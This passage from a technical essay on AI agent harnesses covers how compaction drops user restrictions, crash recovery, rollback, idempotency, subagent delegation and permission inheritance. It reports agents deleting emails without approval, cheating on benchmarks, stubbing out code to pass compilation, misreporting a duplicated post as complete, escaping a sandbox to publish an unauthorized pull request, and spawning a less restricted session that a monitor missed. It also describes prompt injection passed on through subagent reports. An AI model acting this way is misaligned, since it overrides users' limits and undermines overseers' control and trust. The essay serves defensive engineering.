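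Salle and colleagues' results come from more realistic sessions. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program and may not copy the original, use the internet or wrap the original in new code. These three rules were in the first message, and the model was explicitly asked to include lasting constraints in its summaries. Even so, the first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 2.7 rules on average, and Opus 4.6's left out 0.5. This difference may explain part of the rise between the first and tenth summaries, since Opus compacts less often and contributes little to the later figures. The study also doesn't show that losing the rules caused cheating, because the agents that cheated began before the first compaction.

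The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions in which users stated 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In the port, an agent starting the next context can infer much of what the programmer wants from the half-written Rust code, but it can't infer that she told it not to touch the tests.

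Wang and colleagues report a much lower figure, with summaries keeping 17% of restrictions on average. They mostly used smaller open models, and they planted the restrictions in long conversations, many of which were stitched together from shorter ones on similar topics. GPT-5.4-mini kept from under 7% to 98% of restrictions, depending on the material and the summary prompt. No single rate of loss applies to every harness, so anyone who relies on compaction needs to measure the loss in their own.

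Even a low rate adds up over a long session. Take an illustrative case with invented numbers. A harness compacts the context at 160,000 tokens and brings it down to 20,000, which is also roughly where the session started. Each action adds 3,500 tokens, and each compaction has a 0.98 chance of keeping a particular restriction:

(160,000 − 20,000) / 3,500 = 40 actions between compactions

1,200 actions / 40 = 30 compactions

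0.98^30 ≈ 0.55

After 1,200 actions, the restriction has only a slightly better than even chance of still being there. For a 95% chance, each compaction would need a probability of about 0.998 of keeping it. The number of compactions is realistic, since the GPT models in Salle and colleagues' tests averaged between 15 and 28 per run at the 160,000-token setting.

The calculation assumes that every compaction carries the same independent risk, which is probably too simple. In the ProgramBench runs, the first summary lost about as many rules as the next nine together, perhaps because a rule written clearly in one summary is easier to copy into the next. But a later summary can't restore a rule that an earlier one dropped, unless someone states it again or the agent finds it somewhere else.

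### Keeping restrictions outside the summary

An agent can also lose track of an instruction that is still in its context. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs. It trained the model from the GitHub incident to retain them better, and says that the resulting model stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI published no measurements of this and did not say how much of the forgetting came from compaction and how much from the length of the run. Such training can make a model more likely to follow a rule that is still in its context, or to include the rule in a summary, but it can't help much once the rule is no longer in the context.

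Keeping a full copy of the old context doesn't solve this either. An agent can search the session log for an old compiler error when it needs one, but if a restriction is missing from its current context, it has nothing to prompt a search.

It is safer to keep restrictions out of the summary and have the harness reinsert them word for word after every compaction. Chen found that this brought violations back to zero, using about 47 tokens. In his tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness preserves, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's message and by 45 when it came from a memory entry. Prabaker and Wilson describe a similar practice at Anthropic, where the harness regularly shows agents the original specification again.

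Users usually give restrictions in passing, so someone or something has to pick them out. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any restriction into a separate list and attach the list to every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the restrictions. In a two-choice test, where guessing would be right half the time, the share of answers that respected the restriction rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Users can also help by labelling a restriction as important or repeating it, but the gains were much smaller. With one summarizer, the label raised retention from 9% to 22%.

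Restating a restriction right after compaction doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it. When the researchers tried this in the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. That is less than half the earlier rate, but far too high for actions that can't be undone. The summaries were the same as before, so some of them probably still described deletion as the task, which conflicted with the restated rule.

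Where a mistake would be serious, the environment should enforce the restriction. The programmer can make the folder of tests read-only, and Yue could have given her agent access to read mail but not delete it. Those limits hold however many times the context is compacted. They don't cover an instruction such as "show me your plan before any large change", because file permissions can't distinguish large changes from small ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, summaries also kept instructions about how to work less often than any other kind, so these most need to be re-inserted.

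## Recording, resuming and rolling back a session

A harness can re-insert a restriction word for word only if it has kept the original wording outside the context, and the session log is the obvious place to keep it. Engineers keep these logs mainly so that work can continue after a harness or container crashes. Undoing work is harder than resuming it. If an agent goes wrong at 2 a.m. and a programmer notices at 8 a.m., she needs a copy of the files and programs saved before 2 a.m., and restoring that copy won't undo any emails the agent has sent.

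### Restarting after a crash

Anthropic's first design for its hosted agents put the log, the harness and the sandbox in one container. This let the harness edit files directly, and engineers did not have to design connections between separate services. But if the container failed, the only record of the session was lost. Anthropic compares such a server to a pet, which has to be nursed back to health, rather than to cattle, which can be replaced. To find out why a session was stuck, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container. This was rarely acceptable because the container often held a customer's data, so engineers effectively could not debug stuck sessions.

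In the later Managed Agents design, the harness runs outside the container and calls it like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. It writes each event to the session log, which is stored separately. If the harness crashes, the service starts another and gives it the session's identifier. The new harness fetches the log and continues from the last event, without needing anything from the old harness's memory. It can also read just part of the log, such as the events before a particular action, and choose what to pass on to the model.

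If the container dies, the harness gets an error instead of the command's output and passes it to Claude as a failed tool call. If Claude tries again, the service builds a new container from a standard recipe. The recipe might specify which repository to copy in, but it can't include the agent's later work. Any code the agent had not saved elsewhere is lost with the old container, although the log still shows the agent writing it. The agent may be able to redo those edits from the log if it notices that they are missing.

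The new design also made sessions start faster. Previously, every session had to wait for a container to start and copy in the code, even if the agent never used the container. Now the model can begin as soon as the harness has read the log, and the service builds a container only when the agent needs one. Anthropic reports that the median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%, and that the 95th percentile, the wait that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%. The faster start helps people waiting at a screen but makes little difference to jobs that run overnight.

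Resuming a session from the last logged event can repeat an action. Suppose the harness tells a server to publish a package and crashes before it records the result. If it logs actions only when they finish, the log has no record of the package, and the next harness may publish it again. *LogAct* (2026) describes a system that logs every action before running it, which also lets a safety check block the action. After a crash, the new harness can see that the package was meant to be published, but it can't tell from the log whether it was.

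### Discarding a sandbox on purpose

Operators may destroy a working sandbox to free memory. A sandbox does almost nothing while its agent waits for the model's next reply, but it keeps its memory. In *TenonAgent*, Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) traced a coding agent whose sandbox still held about 150 MB after a burst of 469 MB. Dozens of waiting agents can fill a machine's memory. TenonAgent discards idle sandboxes when memory runs short and rebuilds each one when its agent is ready to act again.

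This is safe only under certain conditions, which are also a good test of whether a session could survive losing its container:

- The harness, or another program outside the sandbox, holds the conversation and the progress of the task. Neither depends on the sandbox's memory.
- Each action runs as a new process, and no later action needs a background server, open connection, shell session or interpreter that an earlier one left running.
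- All the files that later actions need are in folders chosen in advance for permanent storage. TenonAgent can rebuild everything else from the original image.
- The last action has finished, along with every process it started, and the outcome is on record.

TenonAgent uses fixed checks, not a language model, to decide whether a sandbox meets these conditions. It stops sending new actions, runs the checks and copies the chosen folders to durable storage. It then saves a recovery record, which links those files to the environment's settings and the agent's place in the task. It destroys the sandbox only after saving this record, so if anything fails before then, the sandbox stays. If rebuilding fails later, the original no longer exists, so TenonAgent tries again from the record and holds back the agent's next action until the environment is fully restored.

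Zhang and colleagues tested this with live agents. The conditions were met in 93.4% of the gaps between actions on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and in all of them on the data-analysis tasks of ScienceAgentBench. Discarding and rebuilding took about 2 seconds each time on SWE-bench and 4 on ScienceAgentBench, and the agents solved about as many tasks as before. The percentages are probably high partly because the agent framework, mini-SWE-agent, runs every command in its own process. An agent with an unsaved document open on a virtual desktop would fail the second condition, so TenonAgent would keep the sandbox however little memory was left, although it might slow the sandbox down.

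### What existing systems save

TenonAgent always rebuilds the latest state. Rolling back to an earlier state requires a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of some or all of the session's state. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 agent systems in *Safe to Resume?* and found three main kinds of checkpoint.

LangGraph and CrewAI, two popular frameworks for building agents, save the state of the workflow but not the files the agent has been working on. LangGraph saves a checkpoint with the messages, intermediate results and pending steps each time the workflow advances. A developer can return to any checkpoint, and LangGraph then reruns the later steps, including their tool calls. CrewAI normally saves a checkpoint after each completed task, and when it resumes, it does not repeat tasks that the checkpoint lists as complete.

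The assistants Hermes and Cline save checkpoints of project files in a hidden Git repository, separate from the user's own. Once a user turns checkpoints on, Hermes saves one before it writes to a file or runs a command it recognises as destructive. It keeps at most 20 per project by default and leaves out files over 10 MB, so it couldn't restore a large database stored in the project folder. Cline has checkpoints on by default and saves one after each file change or terminal command. Cline users can restore the files, the task history or both.

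E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes, can save a whole sandbox, including its memory and running programs. The developer's software has to trigger the save, and restoring it starts a new sandbox from the saved copy. All five products have some form of checkpoint, but only E2B's would bring back a running test server.

### Restoring files and processes together

Programmers most often undo an agent's work with a Git reset, which returns tracked files to an earlier version. It usually leaves untracked files in place, along with packages installed outside the project. Copying the project folder also saves the untracked files, but takes longer as the folder grows. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds for such copies. Neither method returns running programs to their earlier state.

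That causes trouble because programs keep parts of files in memory, so restoring only the files or only the processes produces a combination that never existed. If the harness restores only the files, a server that loaded the newer code will keep running it after it is gone from disk. If the harness restores only the processes, a test program saved at midnight may resume with a list of 40 tests in memory, six of which the agent has since renamed.

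A harness can restart processes and repeat every earlier action instead of saving process state. In Dong and colleagues' tests, this took 14.2 seconds on average, with only 4% of that time spent copying files. It also repeats any earlier payments or messages unless something prevents it. Saving a whole virtual machine is quicker, but Firecracker's own snapshots don't include the disk, so the operator has to save it separately at exactly the same moment as the memory. E2B saves both, and in the same tests it took about 1.07 seconds to save a checkpoint and 0.42 seconds to restore one.

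DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what has changed. Between consecutive steps, the agents in the study changed about 12% of their process memory and 0.005% of their files.

DeltaBox stores files in layers. The agent writes to the top layer, and the layers below are read-only. To save a checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it. Later edits go into the new layer and leave the frozen files unchanged. To roll back, DeltaBox switches to the earlier stack of layers, which takes 0.19 milliseconds. Standard Linux can't change the stack while programs have files open, so the team had to modify how Linux handles layers.

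DeltaBox saves processes using a Linux operation called a fork, which duplicates a running program almost instantly. The original and the duplicate share memory until one of them changes something, and Linux then copies only the changed part. DeltaBox keeps the duplicate frozen as a template and forks it again whenever the agent needs to return to that point. It also writes a fuller copy of the process to storage in the background, in case it later has to drop the template to free memory.

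DeltaBox saves the session's files and process state between actions, when no file is half-written. A checkpoint is valid only when both are complete, and after a rollback no process resumes until its files are back in place. Each checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds, all while the agent is already waiting for the model. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds on average from a template and 9.29 milliseconds from the stored copy.

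These figures come from replays of a repair agent that tries many solutions and goes back to an earlier point about 28 times in a run. On that workload, saving and restoring took 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. A programmer who rolls back once a night won't notice whether it takes two milliseconds or half a second. She still benefits from fast checkpoints, because a harness that can save one after every action will have one from just before the mistake.

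DeltaBox has limits even inside the sandbox. It can use the fast template only if the agent's program has no other processes running, so an agent that has started a server gets the slower method. It also leaves out files outside the task's repository.

### One bad hour

Suppose the port is finished, and the programmer asks an agent to apply a new tax rate. The harness saves a checkpoint at one in the morning. Over the next hour, the agent edits the invoicing program's files and starts a test server that loads them. It then corrects 400 invoices in the company's remote database and emails the accountant that they are ready. At two, a failed test shows that the rate was wrong, and the harness restores the one o'clock checkpoint.

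| What the harness restores | Edited files | Test server | Remote database | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git reset | Tracked files go back; new untracked files stay | Still running the wrong rate | 400 wrong invoices | Sent |
| Copy of the project folder | All files in the folder go back | Still running the wrong rate | 400 wrong invoices | Sent |
| Processes only | Keep the wrong rate | Gone, since it was not running at one | 400 wrong invoices | Sent |
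| Files and processes together | Go back | Gone | 400 wrong invoices | Sent |

A Git reset restores the files but leaves the server in the wrong state. If the agent then tests the server, it will see wrong totals and may change correct code to try to fix them. Restoring files and processes together avoids this, but the program on disk then does not match the database. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Rolling back the sandbox removes the report but does not undo the changes to the database.

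Someone also has to decide whether to roll back the agent's context. If it goes back to one o'clock as well, the agent won't know that it has updated the invoices or written to the accountant, and it will probably do both again. If the context stays as it is, it describes files and a server that no longer exist. Planarian leaves the context in place and gives the harness a note to add that describes the restored state and what happened the last time the agent continued from there, so the agent can avoid repeating its mistake. The session log should likewise keep everything from the bad hour, with the rollback added below it as a new entry, because otherwise nobody could find out about the email.

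### Effects outside the sandbox

The company can at least correct the 400 invoices, since they belong to it. In OpenAI's NanoGPT case, strangers had already seen the result. The model's unauthorized pull request, #287, described PowerCool, a new schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. OpenAI quickly closed the request, which stopped anyone from merging it, but the text of a closed request normally stays readable. The six record submissions that cite the request needed between 2,890 and 3,030 training steps.

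Deleting the page would not have removed the method from those entries. The contestants gained from this disclosure, and OpenAI describes no harm from it, but a leaked customer list could not have been taken back either.

Engineers have three main ways to handle outside effects. They can delay an action until a person or program has checked it, reverse it afterwards, or make sure that repeating a request has no further effect.

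#### Holding actions back

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats a whole task as one transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. The system saves the agent's file changes to a private copy and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks everything together, including which data went into which message and whether the agent had permission to send it. It then either releases the outbox and applies the file changes, or discards both. In the invoice example, the email would still have been in the outbox at two o'clock.

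Checking the whole task can also catch problems that no single action reveals. In one of Cordon's examples, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on duty. Each step is normal, but the summary may carry the key into the message. The team ran 45 workflows that each ended in a violation if nothing intervened. Adaptations of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The team both built Cordon and chose the workflows, so the results don't show how often it would succeed in everyday use.

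Many actions can't wait until the end of a task. An agent that books a flight, for example, needs the confirmation before it can choose a hotel. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside effects into those that the system can hold back, those that it can reverse and those that it can't. Reversible actions run at once, and the system tries to undo them if the task fails. Irreversible ones wait until the task is ready to commit. *Atomix* claims only that this stops irreversible actions that someone has classified correctly, and classifying them can be hard on an unfamiliar website. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted real forms because it expected another confirmation page, so it would have classified the submit button wrongly.

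An outbox can also hold only what passes through it, so staging depends on the sandbox having no other way out. OpenAI's model reached GitHub by getting around the sandbox's restrictions, and an outbox attached to its Slack tool would not have stopped that.

#### Reversing actions afterwards

Planarian uses compensating actions, which are new operations that cancel the effect of earlier ones. It places a small program, a proxy, between the agent and the remote database. When the agent asks to change some invoices, the proxy saves the old values, makes the change and records which rows it affected. The database handles these three steps as a single transaction, so it can't make the change without also saving what is needed to undo it. To roll back, Planarian undoes the changes in reverse order and then restores the sandbox's files and processes. In the example, all 400 invoices would return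 to their old amounts.

The proxy blocks any request that it can't reverse. It would block an email, for example, which makes rollback safe but prevents the agent from doing that part of its job. The prototype handles only database commands. In a replay of 50 database tasks, with a checkpoint after every request, Planarian added about 3% to the total time.

Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime, which won't hold in most companies. If the accountant corrects one of the 400 invoices by hand at half past one, restoring the old values at two would erase her correction. Even a successful compensation rarely leaves things exactly as they were. A refund returns the money, but both payments stay on the bank statement, and the usual way to compensate for a wrong email is to send a second one.

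#### Stopping repeated requests

A resumed session may also repeat an action that already succeeded. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that a response can time out after the change has gone through. For example, the harness may get an error even though a payment succeeded. Retrying may then charge the customer twice, but if the harness doesn't retry, a payment that really did fail will not be made.

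The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that goes with the request. The service stores the key along with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result and does nothing else. This works well with a log that records actions before they run:

1. The harness creates a key for the payment and writes both to the session log.
2. It sends the payment with the key, then crashes before a reply arrives.
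3. A new harness reads the log and finds a payment without a result.
4. It sends the same request with the same key.
5. If the first payment went through, the service returns that receipt. If not, it makes the payment now.

The service also has to prevent duplicate charges when an agent retries a request. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) used mathematical models to look for sequences of events in which a customer would be charged twice. In one draft protocol, the service updates the amount spent before it replies. If the reply is lost and the agent retries without a key that the service has stored, the service counts the same cost again. The proposed repair saves the key, the cost and the result in one indivisible step. In another protocol, the ordinary web interface requires a key for checkout requests, but in the version for agents' tools the key is optional. These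 are possible failures found in the models, not reported cases of customers paying twice.

An agent can still duplicate an action after checking whether its first attempt worked. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to post a software announcement to LinkedIn and the request timed out. The model listed the account's recent posts, then published the announcement again. The first request was still in transit and went through 90 seconds into the test, so the announcement appeared twice, but the model reported the task as complete. In another test, the same model had attached a key to a Mastodon post, and retrying without checking produced only one post.

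Opus made up that key itself, which is risky over a long session. After a crash, the model may rewrite the request with a different key, and the service will then treat it as new. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) concludes from a pilot study that keys supplied by the model alone do not reliably prevent duplicates. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead has software calculate the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the approximate time. The same request then gets the same key, but a reworded email or a much later retry gets a new one. And if a customer owes two identical payments within the same period, the service may treat the second as a repeat and drop it. A key that the harness creates once and keeps in the log avoids both problems, provided the new harness resends the logged request instead of asking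 the model to rewrite it.

Where a service accepts no keys, the harness can at least check before it retries, though it can still fail the way Opus did. The system that restores the agent can also help. Crab, a checkpoint system that *Resume Means Resume* (2026) discusses, gives a restored agent the saved responses to actions it has already completed, so that it doesn't repeat them.

Keys only prevent repetition. A resumed agent can also make a new mistake, such as deleting half-finished records because it takes them for debris from the failed attempt. Neither a key nor a list of past calls would stop that deletion, because it matches no earlier request. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* recommends limiting what an agent may write while it recovers, and comparing the resulting state with the task instead of only searching for duplicates, but it tests neither measure. A search for duplicates would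 have found nothing wrong with the 400 invoices, because the agent changed each one only once.

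## Spawning subtasks and passing work between agents

An agent with 400 invoices to correct or a large program to port can split the work among subagents, which are other agents that it starts, usually with their own context windows. Each subagent adds a session that somebody has to oversee, and the agent that started it usually sees only its final report.

### One delegation from start to end

Suppose the agent porting the invoicing program finds that some totals are a cent off. The cause may be rounding, but to check, the agent would have to read every Python file that handles money, which would fill its context with code it needs only once. So it gives the search to a subagent.

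For the parent, the agent that delegates, this is one more tool call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the call contains a written brief. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, an ordinary subagent gets nothing else from the parent: no conversation, no earlier tool results and no system prompt. It starts with its own system prompt, its tools and, in most cases, the project's file of standing instructions. (A "fork" is the exception, since it copies the parent's whole conversation.)

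The brief therefore has to contain whatever else the subagent needs. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) recommends an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Here the parent might ask for every place where the Python code rounds an amount, listed by file, line and number of decimal places, and tell the subagent not to change anything. Anthropic's lead agents at first wrote much shorter briefs. When a lead agent asked its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

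The subagent now runs its own loop, by default in the background while the parent does other work. It opens 60 files, misreads one, and finishes with a list of 14 places. The harness adds only this final message to the parent's context. Agentic AI's *Anthropic Context Engineering* puts a typical summary at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, from work that may have used tens of thousands. The parent fixes the 14 places but misses a fifteenth because it was in the file the subagent misread.

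Delegating subtasks saves the parent agent time and keeps its context clean. On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, Claude Opus 4 leading Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

Part of that improvement probably comes from using more tokens. Anthropic reports that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. The 90.2% figure doesn't show how a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens, although one agent would have trouble fitting that much text into its context.

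The clean context also leaves out failed searches, doubts and weak sources. A brief, like a compaction summary, can leave out a restriction. If the programmer told the parent not to touch the tests and the parent doesn't repeat this, the subagent doesn't receive the instruction. A rule in the project's instruction file is safer, since Claude Code loads that file for most subagents. But Anthropic notes that two built-in subagents, for exploring code and for planning, skip the file to save time and money, and developers can make their own subagents skip it too.

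### Three ways to divide the work

Anthropic advises developers to choose an arrangement based on who coordinates the work, whether the agents need to exchange messages, and whether several of them will edit the same files.

| Arrangement | Who divides the work | How agents pass it on | Who edits the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agent with subagents | The lead agent, as it goes along | A brief goes down and a final message comes back | Often nobody, since many subagents only search and read |
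| Planner, generator and evaluator | The developer, who fixes the roles in advance | Files that the next agent reads | The generator writes the code |
| Parallel agents on one repository | A script or a person | Changes to the shared code | All of them, so they can collide |

A lead agent with subagents suits research because two subagents can read the same page without interfering with each other. Anthropic's early lead agents often misjudged how many subagents they needed, and some started 50 for a simple question. Anthropic added rules to the prompt, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact and more than ten subagents for complex research. In that 2025 system, the lead agent had to wait for each group of subagents to finish and couldn't redirect one that had misinterpreted its task. Anthropic thought at the time that most coding tasks had less work that could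 be done in parallel than research did.

#### Planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic's two-part harness for building websites let the agent that wrote a feature decide whether it worked. A later harness divides the job among three agents. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification, but leaves out most technical detail because a mistake there would affect everything built on it. The generator then builds one feature at a time.

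Before it writes any code, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree. For one stage of a program that lets people make video games, they agreed on 27 criteria. When the generator finishes, the evaluator tests the program in a browser and grades it. If any grade is below a fixed threshold, the evaluator returns the work with a list of faults. The agents communicate through files, so a reviewer can later see what they agreed would count as done.

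According to Nextpoint, a software company that summarized the experiment, a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 built the game maker in 20 minutes for $9, while the three agents took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's version looked plausible, but the characters didn't respond to the controls. Anthropic's engineer could play the game the three agents produced, although he got stuck at a wall too high to jump.

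With Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped splitting the generator's work into stages and moved the evaluator's check to the end. This version built a music production program in 3 hours 50 minutes for $124.70. The evaluator still found that clips couldn't be moved on the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything.

These are single runs, judged by the engineer who designed the harness, and the three-agent run on the game maker cost 22 times as much as the single agent. A fairer test would give the single agent $200 as well. In early runs the evaluator found real faults but explained them away and approved the work, so the engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its prompt several times. He found this much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. The evaluator still missed bugs in parts of the program it hadn't tested thoroughly.

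### Sixty-four agents on one codebase

The largest well-documented case of parallel coding is a bigger version of the programmer's overnight port. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Porting its 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 for much of the work, so the account comes from inside the company that sells the tools.

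Sumner used about 50 "dynamic workflows", which are scripts that Claude writes to set the order of steps that many subagents carry out. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* says that the first time a workflow is about to run, the program shows the user what it will run and asks for confirmation. One run can involve up to 1,000 subagents, according to Agentic AI's *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*.

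Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the result up as a guide. For each file, one agent then wrote the translation, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. Sumner tried this process on three files before starting on all 1,448. The reviewers saw the changed code but none of the reasoning behind it. A parent agent that can't see a subagent's reasoning may miss its errors, but here the separation helped because the translating agent's arguments couldn't sway the reviewers.

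At the peak, 64 agents worked in four copies of the repository, 16 to a copy. The first attempt at running them together went wrong within about two minutes. One agent ran a Git command that sets aside all uncommitted changes in the folder, another brought the changes back, and a Git reset followed. Each command would have been harmless from an agent working alone. Sumner couldn't give every agent its own copy without filling the disk, so he had Claude add a ban on such commands to the instructions. Where there is room for separate copies, Anthropic describes a Claude Code setting that confines a subagent to its own copy and blocks commands that would redirect Git to the main one.

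Later, when Sumner wanted the code to compile, agents replaced faulty functions with empty ones and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Instructions didn't keep heavy tests from overloading the machine, so he used the operating system to limit the tests' memory and processor time. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

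Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could check both the old version and the new one. They make more than a million checks on most platforms. Sumner reports that all the tests passed on all six platforms before he merged the code, and that nobody had skipped or deleted any. An earlier Anthropic announcement gave a pass rate of 99.8%. The port added about a million lines in 6,778 commits and cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

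The port also introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the feature worked in test builds but broke for some users.

One engineer, Sumner, supervised all this. For most of the 11 days, he read what the workflows produced, and when he found a recurring mistake he had Claude change the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. He read a lot of the new code next to the old, but he couldn't read a million lines, so he also checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences. That seems a reasonable way to supervise work on this scale, but it depended on three conditions that few jobs meet and that agents answering customers' emails, for example, would lack: the old program defined the correct behaviour,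 the tests were unusually thorough, and mistakes stayed in the repository until a person decided to merge.

### What a subagent should inherit

A subagent needs the user's scope and restrictions in their original wording. The harness should add them to every brief, and re-insert them after compaction, so that keeping them in context doesn't depend on the parent agent's memory. Claude Code has an option that appends fixed text to the system prompt of every subagent, including those that other subagents start, except forks.

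A subagent should also never have more permission than its parent. Grida, which makes design software, builds this rule into its agents. A parent that can't run shell commands can't start a child that can, and a parent limited to one folder can't give a child access to others. A child may have less permission than its parent, and that lower limit then applies to its own children. Grida warns that if it made exceptions, even for trusted parents, it would have to re-examine the whole tree at every point where an agent can start another.

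Such a rule sets a maximum, and subagents often get all of it. Kelly points out in *Subagent Permissions Are Inherited by Default* that a subagent in Anthropic's developer kit receives every tool available to subagents unless the developer specifies a smaller set. According to brewpirate's *Agents Overview*, an unofficial copy of the documentation, a subagent whose parent runs without permission prompts also runs without them and can't switch to a stricter mode. The subagent that searched for rounding only needed to read files, but with a shell it could have deleted them.

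Subagents might be safer if they could ask the user questions. Anthropic lists the tool for doing this among several that Claude Code removes from every subagent. A subagent that is unsure whether it may edit a test therefore can't ask the programmer, so it has to guess, or stop and return the question to its parent.

Subagents should draw on their parent's budget, so that the total stays fixed however many agents join. If a parent with $100 starts five subagents and each may also spend $100, the limit becomes $600. Kelly reports that the developer kit sets no spending cap by default. Developers can limit a subagent's number of turns, and Claude Code then marks unfinished output as partial so that the parent doesn't treat it as complete.

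Finally, each subagent needs its own identity in the session log. Claude Code labels a subagent's messages with the tool call that started it, and newer versions of the kit can add an identifier that stays the same if the subagent stops and resumes. Someone who finds a deleted test can then trace the deletion to a particular subagent and check whether the brief from its parent agent called for it.

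A model can also start another session without using the harness's delegation tool. OpenAI found an example when it replayed earlier work to test its new trajectory monitor. To use a command-line tool for Linear, a project-tracking service, OpenAI's long-running model started a second session of Codex, the company's coding agent, inside its own session. It chose an option that gave the new session fewer restrictions, which OpenAI says the job didn't require. The monitor missed the case, which OpenAI judged to be low severity.

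If an agent can start a session with an ordinary command, limits on the delegation tool won't apply to that session. The sandbox has to enforce those limits, because it confines every process inside it, no matter which agent started the process. Credentials need protection too. In Anthropic's first design for hosted agents, an attacker who obtained the access tokens in the container could have started new, unrestricted sessions and given them work.

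### How quickly sessions multiply

Even with the right permissions, subagents can outgrow the people who review them. As an illustration, suppose every agent may start five others, down to a depth of three:

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 sessions

If each session takes 200 actions and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each action:

156 × 200 × 10 seconds = 312,000 seconds ≈ 87 hours

A reviewer would need more than two working weeks to read one night's work. Reading only the 155 subagents' final reports would still take more than 11 hours, because at 1,500 tokens each they total roughly 170,000 words. The reports also leave out the actions that a reviewer most needs to see.

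The total depends heavily on the two limits. One more level brings it to 781 sessions and about 434 hours. If each agent may start only two others, a depth of three gives 15 sessions and a little over eight hours. Limiting how many agents run at once does much less to reduce the total. Kelly gives the developer kit's defaults as a depth of three and 20 subagents at a time, but 156 sessions could still run in turn under that cap. A large tree is also harder to stop, since background subagents may keep running after their parent stops.

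Somebody has to set the limits on spawning before the session begins, and they should plan for the largest tree of agents those limits permit, even though few agents would start as many others as the rules allow.

### Why a message from another agent is not permission

Suppose the subagent that searched for rounding ends its report with two more sentences: "The old rounding tests are obsolete. The user has approved deleting them." The parent can check whether the first is true by reading the tests. The second doesn't permit the parent to delete anything, because the subagent never spoke to the programmer. It may have guessed, or taken the idea from an old comment in the code.

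Permission comes from the user, so a parent agent's brief can pass on some of the permissions the user gave the parent but can't add new ones. A subagent has no more authority than its parent, so its report can't give the parent new permissions either. The same applies to messages between subagents, which some subagents in Claude Code can send. If subagents accepted each other's approval, two of them could authorize each other to do something the user had allowed neither to do. Agents may also communicate where nobody intended them to, as OpenAI's did on an unauthorized message board in July 2026.

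Reports can also carry an attacker's instructions. A subagent may read a web page with instructions planted in it and repeat them in its report. The parent then receives them from its own subagent, without seeing the strange page that might have made it suspicious.

Anthropic has built a partial defence into Claude Code, which scans each subagent's final message before the parent agent reads it. The scan disables text that imitates the harness's own markers or the start of a user's turn, and adds a warning if the message mentions permission settings. It never removes or rewords what the subagent wrote, so a plain sentence claiming that the user approved an action still gets through. The harness can check such a claim against the user's own messages in the session log and block the action if it finds no approval.

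Agents can treat each other's messages as information and still have to follow some of each other's decisions. In Anthropic's three-agent harness, the generator can't finish a stage until the evaluator passes it. The developer gave the evaluator that power, but only over the quality of the work. If the evaluator wrote that a game was good enough to publish, the generator would still need a person's permission to publish it.

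## Containing the session: network, credentials and shared services

An agent that wrongly concludes it may publish a game still needs a network connection and an account to do so. Engineers can decide before the session starts which connections and accounts the agent has. The overnight port is easy to contain because the agent needs very little from outside the sandbox.

### Building the boundary

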